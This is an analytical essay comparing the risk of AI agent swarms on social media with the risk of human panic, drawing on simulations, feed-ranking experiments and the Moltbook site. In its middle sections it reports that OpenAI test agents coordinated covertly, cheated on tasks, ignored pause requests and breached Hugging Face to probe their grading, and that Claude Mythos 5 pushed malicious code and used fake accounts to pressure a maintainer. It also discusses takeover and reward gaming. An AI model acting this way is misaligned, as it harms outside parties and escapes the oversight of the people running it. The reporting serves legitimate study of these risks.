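Simulations are good for studying the agents. If ten campaign agents promote one another without being told to in a simulated network, they could probably do so in a real one, because they would be the same kind of software. Simulations also allow comparisons that would be unethical or impossible with real voters, such as running the same election with and without a swarm of agents.

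The simulations are much weaker evidence about the people a swarm targets. Orlando and colleagues' simulated users received up to 100 recommended posts each round and had nothing to do but respond to them. Real users skim, log off and talk to friends who have never seen the campaign. If language models are also more easily swayed by social pressure than people are, simulations will overstate what a swarm can achieve. They could understate it if the models depart from their assigned profiles less readily than people change their opinions.

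Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. A good test would be to simulate a campaign whose real effect researchers have already measured, such as the Russian operation of 2016. A simulation that showed that operation causing large changes of opinion would be a poor guide to the next campaign. Orlando and colleagues plan to compare their agents with data from verified operations, which would at least show whether the agents behave like real campaigners.

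### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence that agents can coordinate outside a simulation comes from a security failure in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

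Two researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The 1,200 figure covers all the agents that used the message board, though CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* gave it as the number that carried out the hack.

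The group organized itself quickly. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, and the attack was under way by 11 July. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, which other agents split up and passed on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originally came from that coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the rest.

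Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the attack. One agent hesitated because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles the possible shift in norms that Schroeder and colleagues had described, although it happened among agents in a security test rather than personas on a social network.

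The attack was also a waste of effort. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They believed that the scoring system would check how they had found those answers, an idea that agents had taken from a published paper and passed around the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. The agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

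Coordinated agents can do harm even when they are mistaken. Critics of the swarm argument can fairly point out that a thousand agents running on a few similar models don't think independently, so they can share a mistake as easily as a discovery. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, all in pursuit of information they didn't need.

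The evidence on speed is mixed, because the agents were fast but poor communication within OpenAI also gave them a lot of time. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. But OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an improvised message board on 27 June, and staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. Another team had seen message-board activity in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the people who led the response to a related outage in July didn't know about it.

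### Fake accounts in a security test

In the same month, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The model then made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to AISI (2026). The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

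It was the most serious of 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of 43 test runs. These numbers are weak evidence of how often the model would take such actions in ordinary use, because AISI tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*.

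The model may have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise, but that can't be the whole explanation. AISI said at first that it wasn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

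Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar results in other providers' models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this newer OpenAI model attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

AISI describes an AI agent that used fake accounts to invent people and win an argument, without a malicious operator. This is a small-scale version of what Schroeder and colleagues fear, but it involved only one agent and one maintainer, who wasn't persuaded. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents but no attempt to change public opinion. A swarm campaign would need both many agents and persuasion, and neither incident shows that agents can combine them successfully.

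### Why the worst case could be worse

The Hugging Face agents did not have to persuade anyone to let them in, whereas the case for ranking human reactions first is based on the idea that agents on social media must persuade a person before anything serious happens. If agents can enter computer systems directly, posting may be only one of several ways for them to do harm, and one method could make another more effective. For example, a hospital rumor would be far more convincing if the agents spreading it had also obtained the hospital's private messages.

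Crowds also have limits that groups of agents may lack. Rioters need sleep and quarrel about their aims, the police can arrest them, and most want to live in a functioning society afterward. Agents can work without rest, and shutting down one copy leaves the others running. If a model has a harmful goal, all its copies might share it. If such a group gained lasting control of important systems, there might be nobody left who could correct the mistake, whereas people usually survive a panic and can learn from it.

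In the worst outcome that Schroeder and colleagues describe, swarms could spread doubt about election commissions, courts and statistics offices until the public accepted emergency measures such as a postponed election. Officials would still have to order those measures and voters would have to tolerate them, so the harm would come partly from human reactions.

Others fear something worse, an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has for years put a substantial probability on one. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading. The Hugging Face agents were trying to do that. But a takeover need not involve social media, so the risk of one is a reason to fear AI agents more than human reactions in general, but a much weaker reason to fear swarms on social media more than panics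 there.

A large enough disaster can dominate the comparison even if it is very unlikely. Suppose human reactions to AI were certain to kill 100 people over the next decade, and an AI takeover would kill a billion. The takeover would have the higher expected death toll if its probability were above one in ten million. Christiano's estimate is far above that, and someone who thinks it is a thousand times too high would still rank agents first on this measure. By the same arithmetic, it would also be very valuable to prevent a nuclear war started by a human reaction to a false alarm about AI.

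### What would hold a swarm back

Computing costs less than human labor, but the expense would probably still deter a hobbyist more than a government. Orlando and colleagues needed about an hour on two data-center processors for each round of their 50-agent simulation. At that rate, the 10,000 daily posts and replies in the vote-counting campaign would take 400 processor-hours. If a processor rents for $1.50 an hour, the campaign would cost $600 a day, compared with $3,000 for 500 hours of human work at $6 an hour. Both hourly prices are assumptions, and software built for speed could cost much less to run than a research simulation.

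Investigating a swarm is expensive too. METR's team used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to study the Hugging Face incident, and its AI assistants were often unreliable. A platform could not afford to examine every suspicious group of accounts that closely.

Platforms can still remove the accounts, but how soon they do so could matter a great deal. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, withdrawing the 80 agents after 10 rounds left opposition to abortion only 1 point above its level without them. Withdrawing them after 30 rounds left it 5.5 points higher, even after 20 more rounds without agents. If people behave at all similarly, removing a swarm late would prevent further persuasion but wouldn't undo its earlier effects.

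Platforms seem unlikely to act early, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, as Schroeder and colleagues point out. Platforms do have a reason to intervene, since being full of obvious fakes would drive users away. Schroeder and colleagues expect them to remove enough fake activity to keep people engaged and to tolerate the rest.

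## The view that the recommendation algorithm is the shared cause

Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, and engagement also gives them a reason to tolerate some fake accounts. A third position starts from this overlap and holds that the choice between human reactions and agent swarms is partly a false one. A swarm's influence campaign does harm only when people react to it, and the feed largely determines how far both the campaign and the reaction spread. If that is right, the recommendation algorithm deserves more attention than either risk on its own.

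### How a post becomes an action

In the vote-counting campaign, agents post about late ballots and a closed polling place, and other agents like the posts and reply. The platform's model predicts that residents will reply too, so the posts rise in their feeds. A woman sees the same worry from four accounts in a week and concludes that her neighbors have lost faith in the count. She might then stay home on election day, shout at a clerk or share one of the posts. If she shares it, her friends see it under a name they trust, and the platform records another sign that people engage with such posts.

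The hospital rumor can spread the same way when a person starts it. One man posts that an AI system has seized the drug pumps, frightened readers reply, and the feed shows the post to more people. By evening, each reader can see hundreds of others who seem sure it is true. Those people are real, but nearly all of them are relying on one post, so their agreement is hardly better evidence than agreement among a swarm of AI agents.

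Some evidence supports the early steps. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, an effect much stronger than that of emotional language. According to *Troll and divide*, the two chains could join if polarized posts from troll accounts draw more engagement, because ordinary users then end up spreading them.

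A crude formula for the number of people who act is

$$A = N \times v \times b \times a$$

where *N* is the number of posts, *v* is the views each one gets, *b* is the share of viewers who believe it and *a* is the share of believers who act. Suppose a swarm writes 10,000 posts that get 100 views each, while one human rumor gets a million views. If 1% of viewers believe the claim and 1% of those act on it, each produces 100 actions. If the platform halves the views, each produces 50.

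The feed is therefore an attractive place to intervene, but the third position doesn't establish which risk is greater, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. Someone could accept every step of the chain and still rank swarms first, because agents can raise *N* so easily, or human reactions first, because a friend's plea may be more convincing than a stranger's.

The formula also leaves out feedback. Suppose 100,000 people see a post at first, and each view leads, through shares and replies, to an average of *R* further views. If *R* is below 1, then

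$$\text{total views} = \frac{\text{first views}}{1 - R}$$

With *R* at 0.9, the post gets a million views. If a ranking change cuts *R* by a tenth, to 0.81, the post gets about 526,000. A small change at each step could nearly halve the final audience, whether a person or an agent wrote the post.

### Synthetic consensus

How much agreement readers see in the posts they are shown depends on how many independent witnesses they count. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody left a ballot box unattended, and that a neighbor is three times as likely to report this if it happened as if it didn't. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the probability to about 71%. If one operator wrote all five, they should count as one report at most and raise the probability only to about 3%, but a voter who mistook the five accounts for five neighbors would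 still end up at 71%.

Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could exploit this widely, because people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to believe than to evidence. A swarm could plant one claim in communities that agree on little else, so that the claim appears to have support across party lines. The agents could strengthen that appearance by liking the posts.

A feed can mislead people about what others think even if every account is genuine. Readers see the posts that the ranking selects, not a random sample of opinion. If angry people write most of the posts that draw replies, anger will look more common than it is. A swarm of AI agents could use the same effect to fake a panic about AI, and officials might then rush out a bad law in response, even though most of the public was calm.

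Exposing a swarm wouldn't simply undo the damage. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, since people who learn that much of what they read is fake may stop trusting real majorities as well. Exposure also makes it easier to discredit a genuine critic by calling them a bot.

### When real people post what AI writes

A campaign can also combine human accounts with AI-written posts. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call this cyborg propaganda in *Puppets or partners?*. Software generates the messages, and many verified people publish them under their own names. They imagine a partisan app that alerts 5,000 supporters that their side is losing the argument over a tax bill. Each supporter receives a different caption, written to suit their background and tone, and posts it with two taps.

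An organizer behind such an app issues a single instruction, such as "oppose the bill." A language model combines it with each participant's posting history to write thousands of different posts. Monitoring software tracks how the posts perform, and the results shape the next instruction. In an "autopilot" mode, AI also picks the divisive issue and drafts the instruction, leaving the humans little to do except approve the posts.

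Parts of this system already exist. Act.IL, active until 2022, organized civilians to amplify political messages. A newer platform, LogiVote, generates unique comments for people to post on their own accounts. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting that confirmed it had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Evidence on some other products is weaker because it comes from their advertising. Greenfly, for example, offers to "synchronize an army of advocates".

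Such a campaign doesn't need fake accounts. It deceives people about where the opinion came from and how many people arrived at it independently. Under the definitions used here, the campaign isn't an agent swarm as long as a person approves each post, but it isn't a spontaneous human reaction either. It is probably the best example of the false choice that the third position describes.

There is also a reasonable defense of these tools. Local activists fighting a corporation may get no attention unless they coordinate, and people who struggle to write persuasively may hold the opinion that the software expresses for them. In a dictatorship, thousands of critics could post at the same moment, making it harder for the state to punish each one. Kunst and colleagues accept this defense only under four conditions:

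- Poorly funded groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
- Participants can see who issues and pays for the instruction.
- Participants can rewrite the text substantially.
- The operator is identifiable and follows the disclosure rules that apply to other political spenders.

They conclude that the commercial tools fail all four conditions. That seems too sweeping, since the products are known partly from their marketing, but the conditions would be a good test of any particular app. They also concede that it is disputed how well influence campaigns persuade people, and they base their argument on the loss of the barriers that used to make such campaigns detectable.

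Cyborg propaganda is weaker evidence that the algorithm is to blame. Its advantage over a botnet is that the message comes from a friend or relative. A ranked feed can help the message spread, but people trust it because they know the sender, so the same message could work in a group chat with no ranking.

### Does ranking favor hostile posts?

The feed can drive both risks only if ranking favors hostile or alarming posts and seeing more of them changes what people think or do. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking with 806 US users. The researchers collected the top ten posts from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

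The political posts that the algorithm selected expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread). Across all posts, anger was higher by 0.47 SD. If these ratings followed a bell curve, a typical post would move from the 50th percentile to about the 59th for hostility and the 68th for anger. Milli and colleagues found that users wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18 SD, so the algorithm wasn't simply selecting the political posts that users wanted.

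Ranking by what users say they want would not remove the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted posts that way, hostility fell, but mostly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. The researchers could choose from only about twenty posts per user, and a platform with millions might do better.

A feed may promote posts that users don't value because people reply to things they disagree with. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compared the feeds of 715 US users of X with the values those users said they held. The values in posts from followed accounts matched the users' own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

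People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well. Democrats' replies leaned slightly toward posts that conflicted with their values. An algorithm that treats a reply as a sign of interest could then show people more of what they object to, and they would object again. X's August 2026 code gave a reply ten times the weight of a like, so this feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Epstein and colleagues had 961 recorded actions from 149 people, and at their reply rate of 6.8%, only about 65 of those would have been replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

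### Does exposure change people?

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports two parallel experiments on affective polarization, or hostility toward the opposing party, with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, the researchers altered some participants' feeds for a week and left the rest alone for comparison. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices.

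In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved the flagged posts down the altered feeds and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted more of them and raised exposure by 23%. Participants in both experiments rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder.

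Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. That is a large change for one week, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the survey afterward showed no detectable change in either.

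The hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. This is some evidence against the view that engagement ranking favors hostility in particular, although it might still favor political posts in general, including hostile ones. The finding is encouraging for reform, because a platform might be able to demote hostile posts without losing much activity.

A larger experiment, on X's own algorithm, gave a different result on polarization. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The table gives the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the feed they had.

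| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant, and neither is the effect on polarization in the other column. Switching the algorithm on changed some political views, but switching it off didn't change them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people start following accounts that the algorithm shows them, especially conservative activists, and keep seeing those accounts in the chronological feed.

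If so, a chronological feed is a poor remedy for people who have already spent years on an algorithmic one. But most of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, since it wasn't the default, and they may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure.

The two studies' findings on polarization can both be true, because Piccardi and colleagues removed most of the hostile posts, while a chronological feed still shows any hostile posts from accounts the user follows.

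The longest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 users. One ranking raised posts with traits such as compassion and reasoning, another also lowered toxic ones, and a third added credible news. Averaged over all five, polarization fell by only 0.027 SD, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence.

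That last result matters most for the comparison of AI risks, because the worst human reactions so far have been violent. It weakens the case that exposure leads to action, although an average over thousands of people would miss the rare person who attacks someone.

These experiments may understate what a platform could achieve. A browser extension changes one person's feed on a desktop computer, but not the feed on their phone, their friends' feeds or the incentives of the people writing posts. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking. The feedback calculation above gives one reason that might happen, but nobody has measured it. None of the experiments tested reactions to AI or posts by agent swarms, so their results apply to both risks only by analogy.

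### A simulated platform with less ranking

If people would sort themselves into hostile camps without an engagement algorithm, fixing the algorithm would achieve much less. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue something close to this. They simulated a platform with 500 users, each run by a language model with a profile based on US survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another for 10,000 steps.

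The platform soon showed familiar problems. About 92% of follower links connected users on the same political side, based on the paper's index of −0.84, where −1 means no cross-party links. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

In Larooij and Törnberg's basic model, half of each user's ten-post timeline came from popular posts by accounts the user didn't follow, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. Their claim that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms therefore isn't quite true of that model. The version that showed those five posts in chronological order instead is a better test of the claim.

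Attention was spread much more equally in that version. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But partisan clustering did not fall, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Ranking seems to have caused much of the inequality in the simulation but little of the clustering.

The study measured who followed whom, how unequal attention was and how far partisan users reached. It didn't measure hostility, so it doesn't directly answer people who blame algorithms for online hatred. Users can follow only their own side without hating the other side. The researchers call the findings a starting point and note that simulations of this kind are hard to validate.

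A newer simulation shows that this validation can be uneven. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts. Adding two news posts at random positions raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of the users' actions. Putting them at or near the top raised it to 40.8%.

Li and colleagues compared their simulated effect of adding news with the effect in an experiment on real people, and found that the two were similar in direction and efficiency. They made no such comparison for moving posts to the top. That result looks suspicious because each simulated user read all 40 posts at once, so the effect can't have come from people who stop scrolling. It may reflect how the language model handles the start of a long text. Larooij and Törnberg used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, for their main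 runs, though they got similar patterns in the basic platform with two other models.

The field experiments deserve more weight than the simulation, but they don't refute it. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the accounts people follow continue to affect what they see after the ranking is removed. The algorithm appears to be one of several causes, and it affects some of the others.

### What each remedy would fix

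Measures against fake accounts do little to stop a panic among human users, and trying to prevent panic may not affect a swarm of AI agents that acts slowly. Schroeder and colleagues proposed most of the remedies in the table, but only reranking has been tested in large trials on real feeds.

| Remedy | Risk it mainly reduces | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting coordination | Swarms | Undisguised agents wrote similar posts in simulations | Wrongful removal of real movements |
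| Proof of personhood | Swarms | Proposal | Lost anonymity |
| Provenance labels | AI-written posts, including a swarm's | Rewording can defeat text watermarks | Suspicion of people who need help writing |
| Reranking hostile posts | Both | Small effects in field experiments | Power over which speech people see |
| No payment for fake engagement | Swarms run for profit | Proposal | Lost income for accounts flagged by mistake |
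| AI Influence Observatory | Swarms, perhaps some false alarms | Proposal | Slow reports that may spread distrust |

To detect coordination, platforms would scan for groups of accounts that act together too closely for chance. They wouldn't have to decide which posts are true, but genuine protests also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 suspicious groups are AI swarms, and a detector catches 90% of the swarms and wrongly flags 2% of the other groups. It would flag 90 swarms and 198 groups of real people, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to provide a way to correct mistakes. That would help, but a correction would come too late for a movement that gets its accounts back after the vote it hoped to influence.

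Cyborg campaigns would often escape detection because their posts vary and their users are real. Kunst and colleagues instead propose regulating the companies that coordinate these campaigns like political action committees, which must disclose their political spending in the US. These companies sell openly and recruit through app stores, so they are easier to find than a botnet.

Under proof of personhood, users would show that a human controls each account, for example through cryptographic credentials or biometrics. This could make it much more expensive to run two thousand fake accounts posing as neighbors. It could also shut out the millions of people online who lack identification, and a real-name rule would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Letting verified users stay anonymous would reduce that danger if people trusted the verifier. Criminals could still hijack accounts, and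 an operator could pay people to post.

A small subscription fee would be less intrusive but probably not very effective. A fee of $1 a month per account would add $2,000 a month to the vote-counting campaign's estimated computing costs of roughly $18,000 a month. None of this would slow the hospital rumor, because a person wrote it.

The EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark generated content with machine-readable labels, and requires those who publish AI text on matters of public interest to disclose that it is AI-generated. The disclosure rule exempts text that a human has reviewed, which could include much cyborg propaganda. Labels also don't show whether a thousand posts came from one organizer. Stricter checks, such as monitoring how people type, could disadvantage non-native speakers and others who rely on AI to write.

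Reranking is the remedy that best fits the third position, since it could limit the reach of a hostile post whoever wrote it. Its drawbacks were modest in the trial by Stray and colleagues. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and people reported somewhat more negative experiences. The larger worry is who decides what to demote. A filter for alarming posts could demote a true warning about a dangerous AI system along with the false ones, and a swarm of AI agents could avoid a filter for hostile posts by staying polite.

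Platforms could refuse to share revenue from swarm content and could discount fake engagement when they rank posts. Schroeder and colleagues also want audited figures on bot traffic, which would make it harder for platforms to profit from fakes unnoticed. This approach depends on good detection, and it wouldn't deter a government that wants influence rather than advertising money.

An AI Influence Observatory would be a network of universities, civil society groups and international bodies that shares evidence and publishes verified incident reports. It could give regulators verified evidence to act on instead of rumor. With a broader mandate, it might also quickly tell the public that a supposed AI emergency was false. But it would have no power to remove anything, and its reports could come too late to help the victims of a harassment campaign.

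Reranking and an observatory with that broader mandate seem most useful to someone unsure which risk is greater. Someone convinced that swarms are the main danger would have more reason to accept the drawbacks of detection and proof of personhood.

### Where the position fails

A recommendation algorithm can be a shared cause of panics and influence campaigns, but not of every serious harm AI agents might do. Agents that attack computer systems don't need an audience, so no change to a social media feed would have stopped the ones that broke into Hugging Face. If agents actually seized a hospital's drug pumps, the remedy would be to secure the pumps.

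People also learn about AI outside social media. Gauthier and colleagues cite survey figures in which half of US adults say they get news from social media at least sometimes, but only a quarter name it as their main source. A frightened nurse can phone her sister, a television station can repeat a rumor, and an official can overreact to a confidential briefing.

Even on social media, being on the platform may matter more than how it ranks posts. Gauthier and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, while studies that only switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no such effect. Leaving also cuts off posts from the accounts a person follows, so some of the harm may come from ordinary contact with other users.

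## What Moltbook showed about agents and about the people watching them

In Moltbook's first week, thousands of AI agents posted publicly, and the people watching panicked, speculated and placed bets. Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that only AI agents may post, comment and vote. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use its owner's files, passwords and online services.

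Ning Li reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. By 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Some discussed whether they were conscious. Others wrote manifestos calling humanity obsolete, proposed a private language, or founded Crustafarianism, a religion based on lobsters and molting.

Screenshots of Moltbook spread quickly on other social media. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI is supposed to advance beyond human understanding. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. MOLT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke) that launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% in a day. The rise sped up after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed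 Moltbook's account.

Some of the excitement had soured by 2 February. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Karpathy tried agents himself, called the site "a dumpster fire" and urged people not to run the software on their computers. The security firm Wiz had found that anyone on the internet could read and edit Moltbook's database. The exposed data included thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the access keys of 1.5 million agents. An outsider could have posted under any agent's name.

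The database also showed that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A few very large fleets may have raised that average considerably. In the data behind *MoltGraph* (2026), one X account is linked to 2,328 agents, and no other owner has more than four.

Wiz's finding doesn't show that people wrote the posts, since someone can own 88 agents and let them all post on their own. To find out how much the owners intervened, Li looked at when the agents posted.

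### Separating agents from their owners by timing

OpenClaw wakes each agent on a regular cycle, which its developers call a heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions set the cycle at four hours or more. At each heartbeat the agent reads the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. A person can also tell the agent to post at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. Li's method uses that difference:

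1. Take every agent with at least five posts, which gives at least four gaps between posts. Ignore comments, because an agent may reply as soon as another one mentions it.
2. Discard gaps of less than a second, which are probably duplicate submissions.
3. Calculate the coefficient of variation (CoV), which measures how uneven the gaps are relative to their average length:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

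4. Class the agent as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1, and as mixed if it is in between.

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours between posts. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.09. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 14 and 1 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is 5.8 and its CoV is 1.44. Under Li's rule, the first agent counts as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

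Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over two weeks. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of those as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed.

Li then checked the timing classes against two other expected signs of human involvement. One was wording, such as sales talk or signs that a post completed an assigned task. The other was the X account that owned the agent, including whether it had any followers. Neither was significantly associated with the timing classes. Li argues that the signals pick up different kinds of human influence, which is possible, but it leaves the timing classes without support from either signal.

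### The shutdown as a test

The main support for the method comes from an accident. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected people who were actively directing their agents to do this sooner than people who had left theirs running. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (Li seems to have taken the second figure from a shorter sample, since it was 54.8% over the full two weeks.)

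The shutdown alone could have produced much of this result, so it may be weaker confirmation than it looks. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 40 normal gaps and one gap of 44 hours while the site was down, has a CoV of 1.24, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the one that the shutdown caused. If that gap stayed in the data, nearly every agent on a four-hour cycle that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would count as irregular, and the test would be close to circular.

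Li's results also conflict on whether automated agents or their owners came back first. Between 3 and 6 February the autonomous share was 47.9%, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. Li attributes the jump to automated agents resuming before their owners re-engaged, which is the opposite of the conclusion drawn from the first six hours.

Irregular timing has innocent causes too. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent can post off-cycle because another agent mentioned it, the site limited its requests or somebody shut a laptop. It can also check the site and decide not to post. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts after a random half of its checks would have a CoV of about 0.71 in the long run, so Li would class it as mixed. It would have to post after more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

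The method can also miss human influence. Li acknowledges that an owner could schedule posts at regular intervals. An owner could also write a configuration file telling the agent to preach about lobsters and never touch it again, and the agent's timing would look autonomous.

Other tests give much lower figures. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied Li's threshold to a different sample of Moltbook agents and classed 20.1% as human-influenced. A test based on signs of human schedules, such as long overnight breaks, flagged only 8.8% of the same sample. But Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and they suspect that people were running most of the agents interactively. The peaks could also come from agents on computers that their owners switch off at night. Estimates range from 8.8%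 to 54.8%, so it is unclear whether people were steering most of the active agents or a small minority.

### Where the viral posts came from

Li also traced six themes from the headlines, using keywords to find the first post on each one and comparing how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in the theme's share of posts | Li's verdict |
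|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li could classify the first poster for only four themes, and none of those posters was classed as autonomous. This is weak evidence that autonomous agents don't start themes. If they made up 15.3% of the agents and were as likely as any others to start a theme, there would still be a 51% chance that none of the four came from one.

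The falls after the restart don't show whether people had been sustaining the themes either. Li treats a fall of more than half as a sign that they had. But the phrase "my human" fell further than consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency promotion, and Li attributes the phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. All six themes may have fallen because their novelty wore off.

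The evidence about particular screenshots is better. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, who found that several of the most viral ones showed posts from people's marketing accounts or posts that didn't exist on the site. We still don't know who was behind the other discussions of consciousness, which appeared in thousands of posts.

### Fake popularity

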